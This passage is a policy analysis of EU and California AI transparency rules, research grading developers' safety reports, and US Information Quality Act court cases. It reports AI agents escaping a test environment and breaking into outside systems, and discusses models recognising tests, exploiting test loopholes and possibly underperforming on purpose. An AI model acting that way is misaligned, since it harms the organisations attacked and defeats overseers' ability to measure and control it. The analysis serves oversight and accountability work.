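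Fines are the last step in enforcement. *Article 101*, as published by the European Commission, caps them at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in California. The fines of up to 7% of turnover mentioned in some press reports, including The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, apply to other parts of the Act. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

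The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act
- ignores a request for information, or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information"
- fails to carry out a measure under Article 93
- refuses access for an evaluation

The second item is the closest European counterpart to California's ban on misleading statements, but it protects the regulator rather than the public. If the hypothetical developer tells the public that experts found no meaningful help, Article 101 sets no fine for that statement. If the AI Office asks what the experts found and the developer gives the same answer, it omits the exercise in which novices did clearly better. Because "incomplete" is a separate ground for a fine, the Commission could show that the developer left out something the question called for, without having to win an argument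 about the word "meaningful".

The EU's standard of fault is close to California's. In both places, a developer can be fined for a careless mistake but not for an honest and careful one. The European text is clearer about the burden of proof, because the Commission has to find intent or negligence before it can impose a fine.

It is unclear whether Article 101's words about misleading information cover documents that nobody requested. Those words appear in the same item as requests under Article 91, so a developer could argue that they cover only its answers to such requests and not a Model Report that it sent under the Code. The Commission can avoid the argument by formally requesting the same report, but it has no such workaround for a blog post or a press interview. Misleading advertising to consumers may break other European law, which national authorities enforce, but that law was not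 written for claims about weapons tests.

### What has happened since August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within the month. The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq notes that companies need not answer a "simple" request about certain AI systems built on models, although they can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 101 makes no such exception for requests about the models themselves, so companies can also be fined for not answering those.

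On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than thirty companies about safety and copyright, but did not name them, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. Some outlets have since reported this as a safety review of more than thirty developers. According to Mondaq, however, the thirty-odd companies were those that had not published a training-content summary or joined informal talks with the AI Office, and a separate set of requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring went to leading developers. If Mondaq is right, most of the letters concerned the duty to publish a training-content summary, the only duty whose breach anyone can spot online.

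The safety requests followed incidents involving two developers' models. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. A confidential channel is meant to give regulators early notice of such incidents. Commission officials said that both companies had told them before the incidents became public, The Indian Express reported.

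Incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic did not give the AI Office a full picture. On 6 November the Office sent the companies a second round of questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Virkkunen told ECO and other Portuguese outlets that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, which limits what a reporting duty can reveal.

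These steps are requests for information, although several headlines have called them an investigation. In November, Virkkunen still described investigations as something the Commission could open. The AI Office was analysing the answers to its first round of requests. No formal proceedings or fines under these powers had become public by early December 2026.

If the Commission acts on the summer's incidents, it may first have to defend its jurisdiction. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market, and the agents were still being tested. A Commission official conceded that the rules do not apply during the test phase, but said they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market, as happened at Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which reports the exchange, says this broad reading could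 lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

Both sides can cite Article 2. It excludes testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing "in real world conditions", which its drafters probably meant to cover planned trials, not escapes. California's legislature avoided this ambiguity by expressly requiring risk summaries for models in internal use.

### Telling a regulator or telling everyone

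The case for confidentiality is strongest when the details are dangerous. A full account of how testers got past a safeguard, or of which steps a model explained well when asked how to make a pathogen, would help an attacker. A developer that had to publish everything would also write less down. The AI Office can read the full account and compare how different companies tested for the same danger.

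The Commission has few people to read what developers submit. In 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A scientific panel of sixty experts advises the office. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models. Until those are ready, the Commission may not be able to make full use of its power to evaluate models, and the AI Office will depend heavily on what developers write.

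Outside researchers could help, but not if they see only a high-level summary. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers report evaluations and listed what a reader needs to repeat one: the capability tested, the benchmark, the prompts and the scoring method. Scores can change a great deal with the prompts, so a critic who reads only that a model "performed below the threshold" can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the testers prompted it badly. An official with the Model Report can at least look at its samples.

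Dhar and colleagues want public reports on systemic-risk models to include evidence from the evaluations that Article 55 requires. They also want developers to name outside evaluators and to set up a procedure, with deadlines, for answering challenges. Because they chose papers that discuss problems with reporting, their review provides little evidence of how common those problems are. They also did not test whether publication makes models safer. Journalists told the Commission about incidents that the developers had not reported to it, which is some evidence that outside scrutiny adds information.

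According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying a Euronews report, the AI Office also judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed about the summer's incidents were insufficient. Unlike other readers of those documents, the Office could demand more.

Most of the information researchers need to repeat a test would not help anyone build a weapon. Developers could publish the number of trials, the model version, the scoring rule and the time outside evaluators had, and share the dangerous prompts and outputs only with the regulator. The Code permits this but does not require it.

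Because regulators and the public receive different documents, a developer can also send the AI Office a complete Model Report and publish a more favorable version in its system card. Neither the EU nor the United States has closed this gap. The AI Office could see the discrepancy but could not fine the company for what it told the public. California's Attorney General could sue over the public statement but has no routine way to see the Model Report that would prove it misleading.

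## How complete and reliable are the reports that developers publish now?

Researchers have graded developers' safety documents in several ways and found large gaps every time, even at the companies that disclose most. The grades measure how much a document contains, not whether it is true, because the graders could not see the test records.

A report can fail its readers in three ways. The developer may publish it late or not at all, omit details that readers need to judge a test, or accurately describe a test that gave the wrong result.

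### What developers promise in their frameworks

The most detailed grading covers companies' safety frameworks, not their reports on particular models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, 2025) scored the twelve companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The score on each criterion could range from 0%, if the framework did not mention it, to 100%, if the company met it to the highest standard. A company that wrote "we may consider" scored lower than one that wrote "we will".

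The median company scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%, while Cohere came last with 8%. The paper also calculates what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Highest-scoring company | Score for copying every best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
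| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Almost no company described a way to find kinds of danger it had not already listed. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. For the risk of losing control of a model, they typically described research plans rather than safeguards. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

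The benchmark's weights are judgments about how important each criterion is, and its four areas count equally. This weighting decided first place, since OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29% if governance were left out. The low overall scores depend less on the weighting. No company reached 50% in any area, so none could reach 50% overall however the four areas were weighted. But the benchmark is deliberately demanding, and a low score does not mean that a framework breaks any law. The paper also discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and that the grades for Anthropic are based on a version of its framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

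Developers revise their frameworks often, and readers often cannot tell from a developer's own account what has changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the material changes, readers could not tell from the developer's account which commitment had changed and in which direction. This was true of 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. For 30% of the material changes, the developer did not even mention the type of commitment.

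These percentages are less certain than they look. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, Zhu then reviewed about a third of the entries individually, and no second person coded them independently. The percentages also depend on how finely one divides a framework into commitments.

The study identifies a gap in California's SB 53, which requires developers to justify a material change but not to list what they changed. A marked-up copy showing every edit would fix this with little effort, and Anthropic already publishes one for its main framework. In the one revision of that framework that Zhu traced in full, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, two of which were unclear from the company's other notes.

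### What the broader indexes add

Two regular indexes grade companies on more than their frameworks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on what they disclosed about building, testing and distributing their main model. The average was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle, which the paper attributes to companies wanting to avoid a bad score but having little incentive to earn a very good one.

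Most companies disclosed that they had evaluated their models' risks, but often gave too little detail for an outsider to repeat the evaluations. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

The average fell sharply from 58 in 2024, partly because the method changed. The 2025 index revised many of the indicators and added new companies. In 2024 every company had submitted its own report, often with new information, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the material themselves for six of the thirteen. Some companies did also become more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

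The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is closer to an expert opinion. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three companies scored higher on sharing information (B- to B+) than on risk assessment (C+ each).

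The experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so an outsider cannot work out exactly why a company received a C. Some indicators also have little to do with the quality of a safety report. One records whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another whether it answered the institute's survey.

This index comes closest to comparing company practice before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The previous edition dates from winter 2025, and the new one uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Of the eight companies in both editions, one improved its overall grade, three kept theirs and four received lower ones. This does not show that the law failed, because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and much of the overall grade concerns matters that SB 53 does not regulate. The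 institute also found that five companies, including xAI, had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. None of these studies scored the same developers' transparency reports from before and after January with the same criteria, which would be necessary to isolate the law's effect.

California's separate law on training data, AB 2013, gives some idea of how developers respond to a loosely worded duty. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examined the first disclosures under it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted disclosures, but OpenAI's was short and described its sources only in broad terms, such as publicly available data, data from partners and information from users. SB 53 also sets no minimum level of detail for its summaries of safety assessments, so developers could write those in equally broad terms.

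### Missing and late reports

A missing document is the easiest failing to detect. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that made the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework: the four that METR's count had left out, plus the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax. Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the commitments and had no framework either. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish a full framework.

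A company can also publish a framework and then ignore it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Its draft framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, omitted them. Outsiders noticed all this from public documents alone.

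Late reports have received less attention. Wan and colleagues include one yes-or-no indicator for whether a developer discloses its risk evaluations at the time of release, but this indicator does not distinguish a report published a day late from one published three months late. A longer delay matters because customers may already depend on a model by the time they can read about its dangers.

### Reports that leave out what a reader needs

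To judge whether a report describes its tests adequately, a grader needs a list of what an adequate description contains. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote one for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Its 28 questions ask, among other things:

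- what threat the test relates to, and what score would rule a danger in or out
- how many questions the test contained and who or what graded the answers
- which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards switched on
- how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability
- how uncertain the results are, and how human experts performed
- what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether anyone disagreed with it

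Some questions are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. If an answer would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write the standard, then used it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) to grade the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually graded each test separately before all three authors settled the differences, and the companies could object to the results.

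Anthropic's report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least in part for its best-documented test, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least in part by one or more of the reports, so the companies could improve by copying one another. No report met the other seven. No report gave an example question from a test, a full account of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what result would have led to a different conclusion.

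Leaving out one comparison can hide how capable a model is. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed only that the new model was somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. The model had beaten the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, which made the model look better by comparison, but the results overall are still far more worrying than they appeared in the report.

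The researchers chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so a typical report at the time was probably worse. The sample cannot show what developers publish now. The researchers had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites analyses that found a decline. It also says that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods.

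STREAM's first version also excludes studies in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help, and offers only preliminary guidance for them. It therefore would not apply to the report on the hypothetical developer's four exercises, in which novices tried to get help with biological weapons.

EvalCards, the template by Dhar and colleagues, covers more subjects in less depth. A card lists the details needed to repeat each test and the languages and types of input tested, with separate sections for safety tests and outside assessments. Dhar and colleagues filled in a card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, and could enter eleven capability results but nothing under safety or outside assessment. A fixed template makes such gaps obvious, whereas readers could easily miss them in a long prose report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate project, calculates a completeness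 score that developers can use to check their own reports before release.

### Tests that misinform

A developer can describe a test honestly and still mislead readers if the test itself was poor. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology knowledge, which suggested no progress. It disclosed that it had used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used the test's harder format, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden this improvement because both models had reached the highest score it could usefully measure. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so the report is not evidence of bad faith.

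The choice of model version can mislead in the same way. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if a developer tests a model only with its safeguards on, the model will look less dangerous than it may be once users find a way around them.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to correct. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its good results provide little evidence of how it behaves in real use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. This shows that awareness can grow during training, but not how common it is in released models or how much it changes their behaviour.

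More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but does not establish a general rate. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models more often exploit loopholes in tests, in addition to warning that models more often recognise them. A model that exploits a loophole can earn a score without doing the task, so the score does not measure the intended ability.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. This problem is probably most serious for tests of what a model tends to do, such as whether it will switch off monitoring, and less serious for tests of knowledge, because a model can't display knowledge it lacks. But a model might still deliberately answer a knowledge test badly. Developers could help readers by reporting how often a model showed signs of recognising a test and whether its behaviour changed when it did. A report could get full marks on STREAM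 without this information, because none of the 28 questions asks for it.

### Grading documents without seeing the tests

STREAM states that it grades the quality of reporting, not of the underlying tests. A developer that invented a plausible margin of error would therefore gain credit for including one. The Future of Life Institute says it must assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation.

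Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with strong internal practices may get a low grade because it publishes little, while one that writes detailed promises and breaks them may get a high grade. Outsiders cannot tell the two apart without an independent audit.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can use the written record against them if a claim later proves false. That deterrent works only if somebody can discover the falsehood. Detailed reports make this more likely, because outsiders can try to repeat the tests.

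Readers of even a detailed report cannot tell whether the developer ran a test and left it out, so outsiders also need some access to the company itself. This access can include unreleased models. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks of using them inside the companies.

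## What have courts done with the rule that government information must be objective?

The Information Quality Act requires US federal agencies to adopt standards for the objectivity of what they publish. Since October 2002, agencies have had to offer a procedure for people affected by an error to request a correction. The standards are more detailed than the accuracy rules in any of the three state AI laws. But courts have refused to enforce them, and the judges did not decide in any of the appeals described here whether the disputed information met them.

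### What the guidelines mean by "objective"

Congress passed the Act in December 2000 as a short provision in a large spending bill. It orders the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to write guidelines on the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of the information that agencies disseminate. The Act does not define objectivity. Each agency must then adopt its own guidelines, set up a way for "affected persons to seek and obtain correction", and report to OMB on the complaints it receives.

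OMB finished its guidelines in February 2002. They define objectivity in two parts, according to *Information Quality Act* by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). The substance of the information must be accurate, reliable and unbiased, and scientific or statistical results must come from sound research methods. The presentation must be accurate, clear, complete and unbiased. The agency must also put the information in context, which may mean publishing the sources, the supporting data and models, and the likely sources of error.

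Under this rule, a federal agency probably could not have published the hypothetical developer's sentence about biological weapons, because omitting the unfavourable exercise would make the presentation incomplete. The omission would violate California's law only if it were also materially misleading.

Information that has been through formal, independent, external peer review is presumed objective unless a challenger persuasively shows otherwise. Since 2005, OMB has also required agencies to have important scientific information peer reviewed before they release it. For the most consequential assessments, such as those that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, the agency's own scientists generally cannot be reviewers, and the agency must publish a reply to the reviewers' report.

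A stricter rule applies to "influential" information, which an agency can reasonably expect to have a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private-sector decisions. Such information must be reproducible, which means that an independent analyst should get similar results by applying the same methods to the same data, without having to repeat the experiment. The acceptable margin of error depends on how much is at stake.

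Under the guidelines, trade secrets and privacy take precedence over this rule. An agency that withholds data for those reasons must run especially rigorous checks on its results and document which checks it ran. Even then, it must disclose its data sources, quantitative methods and assumptions.

The guidelines do not cover much of what agencies publish, including press releases, decisions in proceedings about particular parties, answers to freedom-of-information requests, and statements clearly marked as opinion. Two of these exclusions were later the basis for deciding appeals.

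### Asking an agency to correct itself

A person who believes that an agency has published something below standard can send the agency a request for correction. The agency answers within a time limit it sets for itself, and a dissatisfied requester can appeal to the same agency.

Denka, a synthetic rubber manufacturer in Louisiana, took both steps. It asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to revise its assessment of the cancer risk from chloroprene, a chemical used at the plant, and submitted new modelling and epidemiological analysis. The EPA refused. Denka appealed in June 2022, and a panel of three EPA executives met that October to consider the appeal, according to the EPA's (2022) letter to the company. The EPA rejected the appeal.

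Few people use the procedure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, looked at thirty agencies in *Information Quality Act* (2015) and found that they had posted 87 requests for fiscal years 2010 to 2014. Three agencies (the EPA, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of the Interior) received 61 of them, and fourteen agencies posted none. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Quality* page lists no requests from 2003 to 2022.

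These figures leave out some complaints and include others that hardly belong. In an earlier report, GAO found sixteen requests that agencies had handled under the ordinary procedure for making regulations. The totals for 2003 and 2004 in OMB's *Information Quality Act of 2000* still include some requests for simple website fixes.

How often requests succeed depends on what counts as success. OMB records only whether the final result, after any appeal, was no correction, a partial correction or a full one. A requester who gets one sentence changed is therefore counted the same way as one who gets nearly everything. Some requests do succeed. The Center for Effective Government reported that the US Fish and Wildlife Service agreed to correct flawed information about the Florida panther after one of its own employees and a group representing public employees filed requests. The employee was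 a whistleblower, so inside knowledge contributed to this success along with the procedure.

OMB tightened the process in April 2019. Its memorandum acknowledged that agencies often extended their own deadlines and took a year or more to answer requests. Agencies now have 120 days to answer unless the requester agrees to wait longer. In an update to its own guidelines, the National Institute of Standards and Technology promised to meet that limit (NIST, 2019). The memorandum also called for wider peer review, more public access to data and better reproducibility, according to Sidley Austin's *New US OMB Memo Changes Processes for Data in Agency Rulemakings* (2019).

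Agencies must now answer a request point by point, show OMB a draft of the answer, and assign any appeal to people who did not make the first decision. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *White House Moves to Strengthen Information Quality Act* describes these changes with approval. The institute, a free-market advocacy group, soon told OMB in its *Petition for Rulemaking on Enforcement of the Information Quality Act* (2020) that two agencies were not complying with the memorandum in handling its requests.

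OMB explained the memorandum further in answers to common questions, *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023). In May 2025 President Trump signed an order on "Gold Standard Science", which requires agencies to be open about their data, assumptions and uncertainties (Bergeson and Hutton, *White House OSTP Issues Agency Guidance for Gold Standard Science*, 2025). The U.S. House of Representatives passed *H.R. 6329* in February 2026. The bill would make agencies update their guidelines so that they rely on the best reasonably available evidence when they issue rules, and it would preserve the existing correction process for influential information used in those rules.

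### No right to correct information: the salt case

The first important appeal arose after the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a federal research body, helped fund two studies and publicised a finding that all Americans could lower their blood pressure by eating less salt. In May 2003 the Salt Institute, a trade association, and the US Chamber of Commerce petitioned for a correction. They argued that the finding held only for some groups, and asked for the raw data so they could test the finding by age, sex, race and history of high blood pressure. The agency treated the petition as a freedom-of-information request and refused it.

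In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not rule on the science. Violating a right that a statute creates can count as an injury, but the court found that this statute "creates no legal rights in any third parties". It only orders OMB to write guidelines and specifies their contents. Since the plaintiffs had no right to the data or to correct information, they had not suffered that kind of injury.

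The plaintiffs relied on *Federal Election Commission v. Akins*, a 1998 case in which the Supreme Court accepted that being denied information can be an injury concrete enough to justify a lawsuit. The Fourth Circuit replied that the plaintiffs were confusing that question with whether someone is entitled to the information in the first place, which *Akins* did not settle. The election law in *Akins* expressly required the commission to let the public inspect certain filings, and the Information Quality Act contains nothing comparable.

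The court's reasoning is weakest on the phrase "seek and obtain correction", which it quoted without explaining why a person whom the Act allows to "obtain" a correction has no right to one. The best answer is that Congress wrote the phrase as an instruction to OMB about what the guidelines should say. A drafter who wanted to give affected people a right could have written that an agency "shall correct" the information and that a person may sue if it does not.

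In 2005, a House subcommittee considered amending the Act to explicitly allow judicial review, but its chairwoman put this off until the courts ruled on the salt case, Greenwire (2006) reported.

### Exemptions: small cigars and a press release

Four years later, Prime Time, a maker of small cigars, lost a similar claim for a different reason. Congress had abolished price supports for tobacco growers and made manufacturers pay for the transition according to their market share. The Department of Agriculture counted every cigar equally, whatever its size, and Prime Time complained that this inflated its share. That share was between 1.05% and 2.5% according to retail sales data, but between 4.81% and 7.78% in the department's figures for three quarters.

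Prime Time appealed its bills and also asked the department to disclose and correct the data behind them. The department never answered the request about the data. A district court dismissed the company's Information Quality Act claim because the Act gave the company no right to disclosure or correction, and because the department's silence was not a final decision that a court can review.

In *Prime Time International Company v. Vilsack* (2010), the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal but adopted neither ground for it. The court wrote that Congress had authorized OMB to develop "binding guidelines", and it therefore deferred to OMB's reasonable reading of the statute, which excluded proceedings about particular parties. Setting one company's bill was such a proceeding, so the guidelines did not cover the data.

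In the same lawsuit, the company also challenged the calculation under the tobacco statute, which gave it a right to appeal to the department and then to a court. It got a hearing on the numbers only under that statute. The department had claimed that the statute required its method. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, called the gap between the two sets of figures troubling, and sent the matter back for reconsideration.

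W. Scott Harkonen's case tested the exclusion of press releases. Harkonen ran InterMune, a drug company whose trial of a treatment for a fatal lung disease had missed its main goal. In August 2002 he issued a press release saying the trial had demonstrated a survival benefit, a claim that referred to a subgroup of patients. A jury convicted him of wire fraud in 2009. The Department of Justice then said in its own press release that he had "lied to the public about the results of a clinical trial".

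Harkonen asked the department to retract the claim that he had falsified results. The department refused, partly because its guidelines, like OMB's, did not apply to press releases. It conceded that he had not altered the data but maintained that he had used them to support false conclusions.

In *Harkonen v. United States Department of Justice* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, agreed with the department. It reasoned that Congress had left OMB to define "disseminated", because the Act does not. OMB had weighed the harm that false information can do online against the cost of checking everything, and the court found its exclusion reasonable. The court expressly declined to decide whether the Act ever allows a person to seek review of the accuracy of government information, or whether the department's statement about Harkonen was true.

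After convicting a company executive over a misleading press release, the government did not have to defend the accuracy of its own press release about him. Excluding press releases from a standard can remove much of its value, because many more people read an announcement than the report behind it.

### Later cases: ozone and the World Trade Center

In *Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality v. EPA* (2015), Texas and its allies challenged the EPA's decision that Wise County, Texas, contributed to ozone pollution above the legal limit. They argued that the Information Quality Act required the agency to use the best available science. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument, noting that almost every court to consider the matter had found that the Act gives outsiders no rights. It added that the Act provides no way to challenge the conclusions in such a decision.

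The Texans still got a review of the science, because the Clean Air Act gave them a right to contest the designation. The D.C. Circuit separately examined whether the EPA had weighed the facts properly, and the Information Quality Act added nothing to that review.

The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Architects & Engineers for 9/11 Truth v. Raimondo* (2023) gives the clearest account of what a plaintiff would need. The National Institute of Standards and Technology concluded in 2008 that fires had caused the collapse of a third tower at the World Trade Center in 2001. A non-profit and eighteen individuals believed that explosives had brought it down. The group asked for a correction in 2020 and sued after two refusals.

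The court explained that a plaintiff who claims an injury from missing information must first show that a statute, on a plausible reading, requires someone to disclose it. The Information Quality Act does not mention required disclosure. Another statute required the institute to publish a report on the likely technical cause of the collapse, but the institute had already published one. The plaintiffs wanted the court to order a different conclusion, but a duty to publish an analysis does not require the publisher to reach the conclusion a critic thinks correct.

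The group also cited the several hundred thousand dollars it had spent on a study to rebut the report. The D.C. Circuit did not count this as an injury either, because an organisation cannot create a right to information by paying to replace it. A court also could not have helped, since it can order an agency to do only what the law requires.

The court's reasoning would have applied equally to a structural engineer who had found a real error in the report, because it did not depend on how implausible the underlying theory was. The building-safety statute also requires the institute to make the records behind its investigations available on request, with some exceptions, but the plaintiffs did not rely on that provision in their appeal. A claim for withheld records would have fitted the court's test much better, because a statute required the agency to disclose them.

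Standing has become harder to establish since the salt case. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff whose statutory right was violated must also have suffered concrete harm. Bloomberg Law's *Will Public Information Suits Clean Up Standing Mess?* (2026) reports that courts still disagree about how this applies to people denied information that the law makes public. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) dismissed a case that organisations had brought over interactive environmental data that agencies had taken off their websites. The court held that the organisations lacked standing to sue under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which the Information Quality Act amended.

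### A report may not be a decision that courts can review

Even plaintiffs with standing can challenge only "final agency action" under the Administrative Procedure Act, unless another statute provides for review. The Supreme Court set the usual test for finality in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The agency must have reached its final decision, and the result must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. Scientific reports often meet only the first condition.

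*Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corporation v. EPA*, which the Fourth Circuit decided in 2002, began when tobacco companies challenged a 1993 EPA report that classified second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer in humans. The report came out years before the Information Quality Act. In 1998 a district judge found that the agency had ignored required procedures and used evidence selectively, and he annulled the chapters on lung cancer.

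The appeals court overturned his judgment without deciding whether he was right. The statute behind the report let the EPA study indoor air and inform the public but gave it no power to regulate, so nobody was required to act on the report. The companies argued that the report still did them enough harm because others were relying on it to restrict smoking. The court held that the reactions of third parties were not legal consequences of the report, however strongly it had influenced them.

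District courts have used similar reasoning when agencies refuse to correct information. The first ruling in the small-cigar case held that a refusal does not change the requester's rights or obligations. A 2013 decision held that the law leaves corrections to the agency's discretion, so a judge has no standard for reviewing them. ACUS, which cites both rulings, says attempts to obtain judicial review under the Information Quality Act have been "uniformly unsuccessful".

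The test gives agencies considerable influence with little accountability. Denka sued in January 2023 after losing its appeal inside the EPA. Inside TSCA's *EPA Faces Rare IQA Suit Over Refusal To Loosen Chloroprene IRIS Value* (2023) described the suit as rare and facing a high bar. The EPA asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that the decisions were not final agency actions, according to Law360's *Denka Performance Elastomer LLC v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2023).

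That same year the government sued Denka for endangering its neighbours with emissions above 0.2 micrograms of chloroprene per cubic metre of air. The government had derived this figure from the disputed assessment, according to the order in *United States of America v. Denka Performance Elastomer LLC* (2023) in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. As a defendant, Denka could contest that evidence. But a firm that can't challenge a wrong figure until the government sues may wait years, and its customers and neighbours will have read the figure in the meantime.

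### Did the cigar case open the courts?

Advocates for industry read *Prime Time* as a sign that courts can review an agency's refusal to correct information. The district court had ruled that the Act creates no right to correction, and the Fourth Circuit had reached the same result in the salt case. The D.C. Circuit could have simply agreed, but instead it asked whether an exemption applied. The advocates argue that this would have been unnecessary if no claim under the Act could succeed. They also point out that the court called the guidelines binding and cited a precedent under which courts defer to agencies that have authority to make rules with the force of law.

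The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, an industry-aligned group that filed a brief supporting review in Harkonen's case, also drew some encouragement from that ruling. In *9th Circuit Declines to Decide DQA Reviewability* (2015), it stressed that the judges had not accepted the government's claim that courts have no power to review accuracy under the Act. *The Ninth Circuit's IQA Opinion in Harkonen v. U.S. DOJ* (2016) said the opinion was consistent in key respects with the D.C. Circuit's and avoided several errors made by district courts.

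Critics think the salt case settled the question. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wishful Thinking on the Right* welcomed it for disappointing those who hoped to use the Act against regulation. On this view, *Prime Time* decided only that an exemption applied. Courts often decide cases on the narrowest ground, and a court that doesn't address an argument hasn't rejected it. Guidelines can also bind an agency without giving outsiders a right to sue, much as an employer's rules can bind an employee even though customers can't enforce them.

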